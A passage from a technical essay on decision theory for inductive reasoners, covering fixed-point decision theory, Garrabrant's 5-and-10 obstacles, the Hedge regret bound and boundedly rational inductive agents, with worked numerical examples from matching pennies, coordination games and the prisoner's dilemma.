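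Ngo takes this idea from FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), which Abram Demski wrote up in 2023 from ideas that he and several others had developed. A reasoner in FixDT starts with a map from each forecast she might hold to the forecast that would be correct if she held it. For the weather, the map is constant, because rain does not depend on what she believes. For a robot that runs its motor exactly when it is more than 75 percent confident that the motor will run, the map takes every forecast above 0.75 to 1 and the rest to 0.

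She may then settle only on a stable forecast, and she must pick the one with the highest expected value by her own estimate. The robot has two stable forecasts, 0 and 1. If it expects to do better with the motor running, it picks 1 and the motor runs. The robot needs no list of possible actions, because its actions are whatever parts of the world respond to its beliefs in this way.

Demski requires the map to be continuous, since otherwise there may be no stable forecast to pick, as in the epidemic example. The sentence about a price below one half has the same kind of jump. If its map is instead 1 up to 0.49, falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.51 and stays there, it has a stable forecast at 0.5. The sentence itself really does jump, but Demski argues that the map describes what the reasoner believes, and that its continuity reflects the limits of her self-knowledge, since she cannot tell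 exactly which side of one half she is on.

The second rule can change the outcome of the meeting game. Suppose the café is nicer, and meeting there is worth 2 to each friend while meeting at the station is worth 1. Under Skyrms's rule, if each friend starts 25 percent confident that the other will go to the café, each values the café at 0.5 and the station at 0.75, so they gradually settle on the station. A friend who uses FixDT, and believes that the other will go wherever she is certain of going, compares the two stable forecasts and picks the café.

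FixDT can give the matcher a reason to toss a coin. Suppose she plays heads with exactly the probability p that she forecasts, so that any forecast of her own choice is stable. Her opponent can read p but cannot foresee which side she will play. If p is above one half, he plays tails and she earns 1 − 2p on average, which is −0.4 when p is 0.7. If p is below one half, he plays heads and she earns 2p − 1 on average. Only a forecast of one half avoids an expected loss, and with it she breaks even. Her forecast matters because he responds to it, whereas the ordinary analysis takes his odds as given and all her options earn the same.

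All this depends on her map being right about the other player. Take the pair who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose each thinks the other will go along with any outcome they themselves are certain of. Then the one who prefers Bach settles on the forecast that both will be at Bach, and the other settles on the forecast that both will be at Stravinsky. They go to different concerts and both forecasts fail. In the original meeting game, the café and the station are equally good, so the second rule gives no way to choose between them.

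### Whether she is still an inductive reasoner

FixDT's second rule uses the reasoner's own goals. She can still be an inductive reasoner, who by definition avoids deducing what *others* will do from *their* goals. She could learn from experience that her friend turns up wherever she is sure of going, without considering why. But without goals of her own, she would have two stable forecasts and no basis for choosing between them.

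*On decision-prediction fixed points* goes further, proposing that a reasoner who models herself well enough decides by predicting what she will do, so her real decision is which stable forecast to adopt. On this view, weakness of will is a failure of self-prediction. One reader replied that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else, like a man who expects to gamble his money away.

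The map is harder to learn than an ordinary regularity because she sees only what happens under the forecasts she actually holds. Suppose she in fact goes to the café whenever her forecast of going there is above one half, and otherwise goes to the station. Under a rival hypothesis, the correct figure is always half her forecast. If she gives the rival 80 percent of the weight and the true hypothesis the rest, her combined map takes a forecast of 1 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.44, and 0.44 to 0.18. The only stable forecast is zero. So she forecasts the station and goes there, as both hypotheses predict, and she never gets evidence against the false one.

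Demski thinks she may be able to learn the stable forecasts that attract, where a near miss produces an outcome closer to the stable point than her forecast was. If she is 95 percent confident of the café and always goes, hypotheses that gave it a higher probability gain credit. Other stable forecasts repel. In one of his examples, a news network forecasts bank runs and helps to cause them by reporting its forecasts, and there are always about 5 percent more runs than it forecast. A forecast of no runs would be stable, but an honest network that starts above zero keeps revising upwards, and the runs increase with its forecasts. The stable forecasts for the hand that copies the matcher's forecast neither attract nor repel, so experience does little to help her find out that she controls it.

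### The 5 and the 10

The same difficulty arises for an agent that compares its actions. Scott Garrabrant, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that can take 5 or 10 and receives the amount it takes. It uses a logical inductor to predict the payoff of each choice, then takes the one with the higher predicted payoff. One would expect it to learn to take the 10.

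The agent may never take the 10. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking the 10 would bring nothing. The bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent doesn't take the 10. The trader also bets, correctly, that taking the 5 brings 5. The agent compares 5 with nothing and takes the 5, so the market cancels the false bet and the trader loses no money. The trader can repeat both bets every day. The prices still meet the definition of a logical inductor, since nobody can make money from a bet that the market always cancels.

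One reader of the post commented that an agent could prove that taking the 10 brings 10. That would solve this example, but Garrabrant's case represents decisions where the agent has no proof and must generalise from experience. Another reader asked whether the rich trader was too special a case. The reply was that the detailed behaviour of a logical inductor is hard to analyse, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

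The standard remedy is exploration. On a small share of days, chosen in a way that the agent cannot predict, it takes an action regardless of what it expects. The trader's bet about the 10 then comes due and loses, and the agent learns to take the 10 on nearly all other days. This is costly if some of the actions are disastrous. (Theories of bounded inductive rationality have another remedy, in which the agent tests rules that promise more.)

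Garrabrant thinks exploration has a worse fault. Suppose the agent also receives a large reward for being predictable in the right way, for example 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor gives to its taking the 5. It explores each action on 1 percent of days:

| What the agent usually takes | Reward on a day it takes the 5 | Reward on a day it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
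| The 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Taking the 10 earns 5 more in both rows, because the prediction is already in place when the agent explores. So the agent learns to take the 10, and ends up with about 11 a day instead of about 104. Taking the 10 is better when the agent departs unpredictably from its habit, but the agent applies this lesson to the habit itself. Similarly, suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates with an opponent who imitates it. The agent will find that its random defections raise its payoff. It therefore learns to defect, and so does the opponent.

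FixDT would get this case right if the agent knew its map from forecasts to outcomes. If the agent forecasts that it will take the 5 with probability p, and does so with that probability, it expects 100p + 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 95p. This is highest at p = 1, so the agent takes the 5 and receives 105. But it would need to know what would happen under forecasts it has never held. Ngo objects that FixDT's search for the best stable forecast brings back the original 5-and-10 problem and requires the agent to find every stable forecast before it can act.

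In Garrabrant's other obstacle, the agent learns whether a hidden coin fell heads or tails and then takes the 5 or the 10. If the coin fell heads, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100, provided that a powerful predictor who has not seen the coin expects it would have taken the 5 after tails. The best plan is to take the 10 after heads and the 5 after tails, which earns (110 + 5)/2 = 57.5 on average. But after tails the agent cannot get the reward and the 10 is worth more, so an agent that decides after seeing the coin always takes the 10 and earns 10.

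Poker players face this problem whenever they play weak cards the same way as strong ones, accepting some losses so that opponents cannot tell which they hold. An agent that used ordinary probabilities could choose a plan using the beliefs it had before seeing the coin. Garrabrant reports that nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs do not come from a fixed starting point it could return to. Here too the agent would do better if it could choose what others can predict about it, but by the time it chooses, it can only choose an action.

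### Goals as another kind of belief

FixDT treats actions as beliefs but keeps goals separate. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), which is mainly about how to understand large language models, proposes that goals are beliefs too. An action is a belief that becomes more likely when the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is something the predictor thinks is probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it does not depend on the predictor's actions. "I will freeze" does depend on them, but it is not a goal because the predictor thinks it is improbable. One paragraph of *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents* contains the same idea.

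The proposal includes the caveat that its definition of an action is too broad. "I will be hydrated" also becomes more likely when the predictor believes it, but being hydrated is a result of drinking, not an action. The suggested repair is to count as actions only the smallest set of self-confirming beliefs that contains everything the predictor has learned about how its body or machinery responds to it. The definition of a goal also leaves out most ambitions. A future Olympic champion probably doesn't expect a medal at first, and the proposal contains only a sketch of how a built-in bias towards a belief might function as an ambition.

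A more serious problem is that some probable results of our actions are unwelcome. The man who expects to gamble his money away thinks he will probably be poor, and whether he becomes poor depends on what he does, so by the definition poverty is one of his goals. The definition may describe what an observer could predict about him, but under it he has no way to object to his own forecast.

Ngo has a version in which desire plays a larger role. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 36 percent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 percent chance if she does not. She is 25 percent confident that she will train, so her overall chance of winning is 12 percent. One could represent her goal as active inference, a theory of the brain, does, by fixing her belief that she will win at a higher figure. If she fixes it at 28 percent, her beliefs become consistent again when she is 75 percent confident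 that she will train. This is an improvement, but someone who wants to win should just train. If she fixes it at 50 percent, no level of confidence that she will train makes her beliefs consistent, so she has to distort her beliefs about the effect of training.

Ngo proposes a weak upward pull on the belief in winning, which he calls a drive. Evidence fixes the figures of 36 and 4 percent but not the forecast of training, because any value of that forecast would make itself true. Even a tiny drive can therefore raise it to 1. Drives do the job of FixDT's second rule without a search through every stable forecast, but Ngo acknowledges that she may get stuck. For example, friends who start out 25 percent confident of the nicer café would expect a small shift towards it to leave them worse off, so a drive that works by small shifts takes them to the station.

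The 2026 proposal's author has since raised the worry that, if actions are just beliefs that come true, the feeling of choosing may be no more than uncertainty about how one's beliefs will settle. A logical inductor's beliefs settle as it reasons, so this uncertainty would fade, and its agency with it. This worry is related to Levi's view that nobody can choose an option she is certain she will reject.

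The worry applies best to choices that a reasoner can learn to foresee, such as taking the 10. It applies less well to matching pennies against an opponent who reads her prices. Each round brings a new sentence about what he will do, and its price stays near one half however long she has been reasoning. This lasting uncertainty does not help her decide which side of the coin to play.

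## Acting by trying rules and keeping those that pay

If a matcher's forecast of her opponent stays near one half, she can stop trying to improve it and instead track what heads and tails would each have earned in past rounds. She can then favour whichever would have earned more, without predicting his next move or working out what he wants. The best case for letting induction guide action rests on such methods, because some have guarantees that hold even against an opponent who is studying her.

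### Regret and the Hedge method

A player's regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the actions she took. Suppose a win at matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss 0, she wins when the pennies match, and her opponent plays heads in 6,000 of 10,000 rounds. Always playing heads would have earned her 6,000. If she earned 5,700, her regret is 300, or 0.03 a round.

Hedge is a method that keeps regret low. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to work by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, who called their version weighted majority, and by Freund and Schapire in 1997. It has three steps:

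1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. See what each action would have earned in that round, multiply its weight by e^(ηr), where r is the amount, and return to step 2.

For K actions and T rounds, *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) sets the learning rate, η, at √(8 ln K / T), which is 0.0235 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. At this rate the matcher changes her probabilities slowly. She plays heads with probability 0.56 if heads would have won ten more rounds than tails so far, and with probability 0.91 if it would have won a hundred more.

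Her regret stays low because the total of the weights links her earnings to those of the best action. Let G be her total earnings, averaged over her random draws, and let G* be what the best fixed action would have earned. The total weight is at least the best action's own weight, e^(ηG*). It also grows quickly only if she is earning. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a round in which she earns g on average multiplies the total by at most e^(ηg + η²/8). The total starts at K, so after T rounds it is at most K × e^(ηG + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together gives

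G* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, each term on the right is about 29.4, so the matcher's regret is at most about 59 on average, or 0.006 a round. Against the opponent who plays heads 6,000 times, she earns at least about 5,941 on average. A simpler proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a limit twice as large. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) notes that Hedge is minimax optimal, which means that no other method has a substantially better worst case.

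The matcher can also apply Hedge to rules instead of single actions. Because the limit depends on K only through its logarithm, using a thousand rules raises it from 59 to just 186. Suppose her opponent alternates between heads and tails. Playing the same side every round would earn 5,000, but the rule "play the opposite of his last coin" would win almost every round. If that rule is among her thousand, she earns at least about 9,800. The regulars at Arthur's bar also chose among rules, but they kept the ones with the most accurate forecasts, while Hedge keeps the ones that would have earned the most.

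Hedge limits losses without requiring accurate forecasts, so none of this conflicts with Foster and Young's theorem that at least one optimising player may forecast badly forever.

### Keeping the current draw hidden

The guarantee requires only that the opponent not see the matcher's current random draw before he chooses. He may know her method, all her past draws and even her current probabilities. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) uses a stricter condition, in which the opponent fixes all the payoffs before play begins.

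Suppose he uses her probabilities against her, playing tails whenever she is more likely to play heads, and heads otherwise. In the first round she is equally likely to play either, so he plays heads. Her probability of heads rises to 0.506, so he plays tails, and her probability falls back to one half. This cycle repeats, and over 10,000 rounds she wins about 4,971 times on average. She would have won 5,000 times by always playing heads or by always playing tails, so her regret is about 29.

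If she skips the random draw and plays the side with more weight, he can work out her choice and win every round, so she earns nothing. But either heads or tails would have won in each round, so one of them would have won at least 5,000 times, and her regret is at least 0.5 a round. The same is true of any deterministic rule that the opponent can run, however sophisticated.

Tossing a fair coin would have given her 5,000 wins against the clever opponent, slightly more than Hedge did. Against the man who plays heads 60 percent of the time, the coin also gives her 5,000 wins, but Hedge gives her at least 5,941. So by using Hedge instead of the coin, she gives up at most about 59 wins for the chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

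Regret, however, compares the player's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned against the choices her opponent actually made. It does not account for how he would have responded if she had always taken that action. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Hedge therefore learns to defect against an imitator, just as Garrabrant's exploring agent does.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a version of Newcomb's problem to show how much an agent can lose by minimising regret. The agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. If the agent always takes the first, it earns 0.75, but the second would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25. If it always takes the second, it earns 0.25 and has no regret, because the first would have paid the same. An agent that minimises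 regret therefore earns a third of what it could have earned.

### Rules that promise a reward

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a different standard, defined without reference to the rewards that untaken options would have given. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, which is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule for choosing an option and estimating its reward. The agent considers a large class of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements.

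The first is that it does not overestimate in the long run. If e(t) is its estimate in round t and r(t) is the reward it receives, then

[(e(1) − r(1)) + … + (e(T) − r(T))] / T

must have no positive limit, even along a subsequence, as T grows.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses that outpromise the agent, meaning that their promise h(t) is higher than e(t) in some round. If a hypothesis does this only finitely often, the agent may ignore it. Otherwise the agent must keep testing it, and a test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r(t) − h(t) over its tests so far. The values of this record in the rounds where the hypothesis outpromises the agent must tend to minus infinity. The agent can therefore keep rejecting the hypothesis's higher promises only if r(t) keeps falling short of h(t) in tests.

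The paper illustrates the need for a new standard with a choice between two options. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that chooses the first option gets 1/2 when it could have had 1, and one that chooses the second gets 0 when it could have had 1/2. Its regret is 1/2 in every round either way, so it is pointless to demand low regret from such an agent.

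A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option. The hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 1/2" is always correct, so from some point on the agent must estimate at least 1/2. It may not overestimate, so its actual reward must also be 1/2 on average. Only the safe option can provide this, because the other option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it. The agent avoids the 5-and-10 problem for the same reason, as it must try a rule that correctly predicts the larger reward.

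The argument extends to gambles. Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a fixed sum, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, or a bet that pays 1 if some very distant binary digit of π is 1. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, the bet is worth 0.5 to it. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49, or even 0.499, will earn more than it promises over many tests. The agent must therefore come to estimate that it will earn at least 0.5 when the sum is 0.3 and at least 0.8 when the sum is 0.8. To earn that much, it has to take the bet in nearly all the low-sum rounds and the sum in nearly all the others, for an average of 0.65.

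Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for pseudo-random lotteries in general. A lottery's payoffs count as random with mean μ if nobody with the agent's computing power can select in advance an infinite series of rounds whose average payoff differs from μ. If such a lottery is available in every round and the agent can efficiently compute its mean, the agent's long-run average reward is at least μ. The same holds with probability 1 for truly random lotteries with independent draws.

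This can help the matcher if "let a coin decide" is one of her options. When her opponent cannot foresee the toss, that option has an expected reward of one half whatever he plays, so she learns to earn at least that much. Without that option, an opponent who can run her program can beat her every time. Any hypothesis that predicts a reasonable reward for her then fails all its tests, so her estimates fall to zero and she meets both requirements even though she loses every round.

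### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than it delivers goes broke. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time.

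The agent always needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. If a hypothesis could run the agent's program, it could recommend a different option from the one the agent was about to take, and promise a reward of 1. It would keep promising more than the agent does, and the agent would never test it.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis promises 0.4 and always delivers it, while the tenth could deliver 0.5. The tenth cannot win the auction until it has saved more than 0.4, which takes about 10^17 rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the paper's conditions, it takes only about 430 rounds. Both agents satisfy the criterion for bounded rationality, so meeting it gives no indication of how soon an agent will act well.

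### What two such agents can settle into

Their folk theorem describes what can happen when two of these agents play each other. It depends on each player's maximin payoff, the most that a player can be sure of getting from a single fixed action. In a prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. The maximin payoff is 1, because a defector always gets at least that. (Dividing all the payoffs by 3 puts them in the theory's range.)

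The theorem applies to any pattern of play, coordinated or not, that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs. For each such pattern, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play settles into it, or into one as close to it as we like. Conversely, if each agent considers at least the simplest hypotheses, neither will average less than its maximin payoff in the long run.

Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so it is one of the possible patterns. Oesterheld and colleagues count this in the theory's favour, since their agents care only about the current round and many other methods of learning lead to defection. But the way they construct the cooperating agents makes the result less impressive. Each agent estimates that it will get, say, 1.5. In most rounds both cooperate and test nothing. In a small share of rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that predict more than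 1.5, and the other plays whatever hurts the tester most. The hypothesis "defect and expect 3" therefore gets 1 in every test. It would have got 3 in an ordinary round, but the agent never tests it in one.

The criterion permits this because it does not require the test rounds to resemble the others. A fairer test, such as one that chooses the test rounds at random and hides them from the other player, would show that defecting yields 3.

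In matching pennies, the theorem rules out almost nothing. With payoffs of 1 and 0, either fixed action can lose every time, so both players' maximin payoffs are zero. There are pairs of agents that meet the criterion in which the matcher wins about 99 percent of rounds, and others in which she wins about 1 percent. In the meeting game, the friends could find each other every day or only once a month. By contrast, a matcher using Hedge could count on winning at least 49.4 percent of 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, provided her draws stayed hidden.

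This is an existence theorem, and two particular agents, with particular auctions and allowances, will follow a definite course, just as two friends who share a starting forecast will end up at a definite place. But the auctions and allowances then determine who wins, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one set to another. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies with which their agents play each action converge to those of a mixed Nash equilibrium.

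### Agents that forecast themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that can come to cooperate without such convenient tests. An embedded Bayesian agent predicts its own actions along with its surroundings. Each of its hypotheses, called a "universe", fully describes how the agent and everything around it behave together. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after each of its own actions as well as each observation.

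The agent works out what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken each action, then picks the action with the best prospects. Its choice can therefore change its forecast of another agent that it cannot influence. The agent can evaluate an action without knowing how likely it is to take that action, which fits Spohn's view that forecasts of one's own actions are useless for choosing. But it must give every action a positive probability, because otherwise it could not work out what taking that action would be evidence for.

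In their main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs above, and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability α that it is, and otherwise thinks that the other's program is a random draw from a pool of programs. Let c be the current probability of a copy, and let q be the chance that an unrelated player would cooperate. A copy does whatever the agent does, so the two actions are worth

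- cooperating: 2c + (1 − c) × 2q
- defecting: c + (1 − c) × (1 + 2q)

The first minus the second is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

The two agents always act alike, and each round of matching actions is evidence that they are copies. Suppose that one tenth of the programs in the pool always defect. Of the rest, half first cooperate in round one, half of the remainder in round two, and so on. If α is 0.2, both agents start by defecting. The probability they assign to being copies rises to 0.31 after one round, 0.43 after two and 0.54 after three, so they cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is below about 0.09, the probability never reaches one half and the agents defect forever, because a long run of defections could also come from two unrelated programs that always defect.

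The agents in this example are inductive reasoners. Each relies on the fact that the two have acted alike, and never considers what the other wants. A causal decision theorist would object that one agent's choice has no effect on the other's, so defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world should not treat its choice as an intervention from outside, because doing so ignores what the choice reveals about similar agents.

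The outcome still depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a high value, because a universe with two copies of one program has a description about half as long as one with two different programs. They also show that an ordinary Bayesian agent would cooperate if it gave enough weight to the hypothesis that its surroundings copy its action. The agent would never discover that this hypothesis is false, though it is, because the other player chooses at the same time.

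Their general results for repeated games in which everyone sees all the actions also require a grain of truth, this time about a universe that includes the agent itself. The agents' play then approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The agents may still play badly, because when they are also unsure about the rewards, any set of deterministic strategies can be such an equilibrium given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may never leave its routine because it would take any departure as a sign that it lives in a world with terrible rewards.

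The paper gives the agents a grain of truth among a large class of universes by using reflective oracles or a related device of its own, both of which are uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that sharing one such device gives the agents a "precomputed consistency" and that practical versions will probably lack the grain of truth.

### One announcement, heard once

All of these methods require the agent's own rewards, and none requires information about what anyone else wants. However, most of their guarantees depend on repetition. With two actions, Hedge's limit on average regret is 0.1 after 35 rounds and 0.05 after 139. For a single round the limit is 0.59, which is useless because choosing by a fair coin never gives an average regret above 0.5.

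The student with one free evening a week has five actions, one for each day he could prepare for. Over 100 weeks, Hedge limits his regret to about 9. In the invented record of past exams, the best fixed day would have been right 25 times, so he can count on being ready at least 16 times. Picking a day at random would make him ready 20 times on average. Hedge will usually do better than its worst case, but over two and a half school years its guarantee is too weak to be useful.

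A student who uses Hedge and hears only one announcement, from a teacher he has never met, picks one of the five days at random. This is the best he can do against a teacher who wants to catch him out, but he has not learned it from experience. It is a poor choice if the teacher has just said that she wants everyone to have as long as possible to prepare, and he has had no trials from which to learn that.

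Embedded agents have a similar difficulty. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperates only if it already thinks the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy of itself, so its choice depends on its prior beliefs. The student has even less basis for choosing, because he has no reason to think the teacher chooses as he does.

Trials can also be harmful. Hedge avoids some of this harm in the exam game, because after the exam the student knows what each choice would have earned. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns only from what it does. If the rule "never study" keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must try it again and again. That is tolerable for weekly quizzes but not for an exam that decides whether the student graduates. Meulemans and colleagues make the related point that random exploration can leave an agent unable to affect anything, in which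 case every strategy counts as optimal.

Defenders of learning by trial can fairly reply that no announcement is entirely new. Oesterheld and colleagues allow a different decision problem in every round, and a hypothesis can be any rule that the agent has the resources to compute. One such rule might be "when people tell you what they want, work out what would serve it, and prepare for that". If this rule has worked for the student with parents, shopkeepers and other teachers, he can follow it now. Trials would then be his reason for trusting the rule, but in following it he would still be predicting what the teacher will do from her goal.

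Even so, the theory guarantees him nothing about this exam, because it limits only long-run averages. Suppose that exam announcements come in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with other decisions in between. An agent could expect the full reward at every exam, prepare for the wrong day each time and get nothing. It could still meet the theory's criterion, because its average overestimate over all rounds would shrink to zero and no hypothesis could promise more than the agent already expected in the exam rounds.
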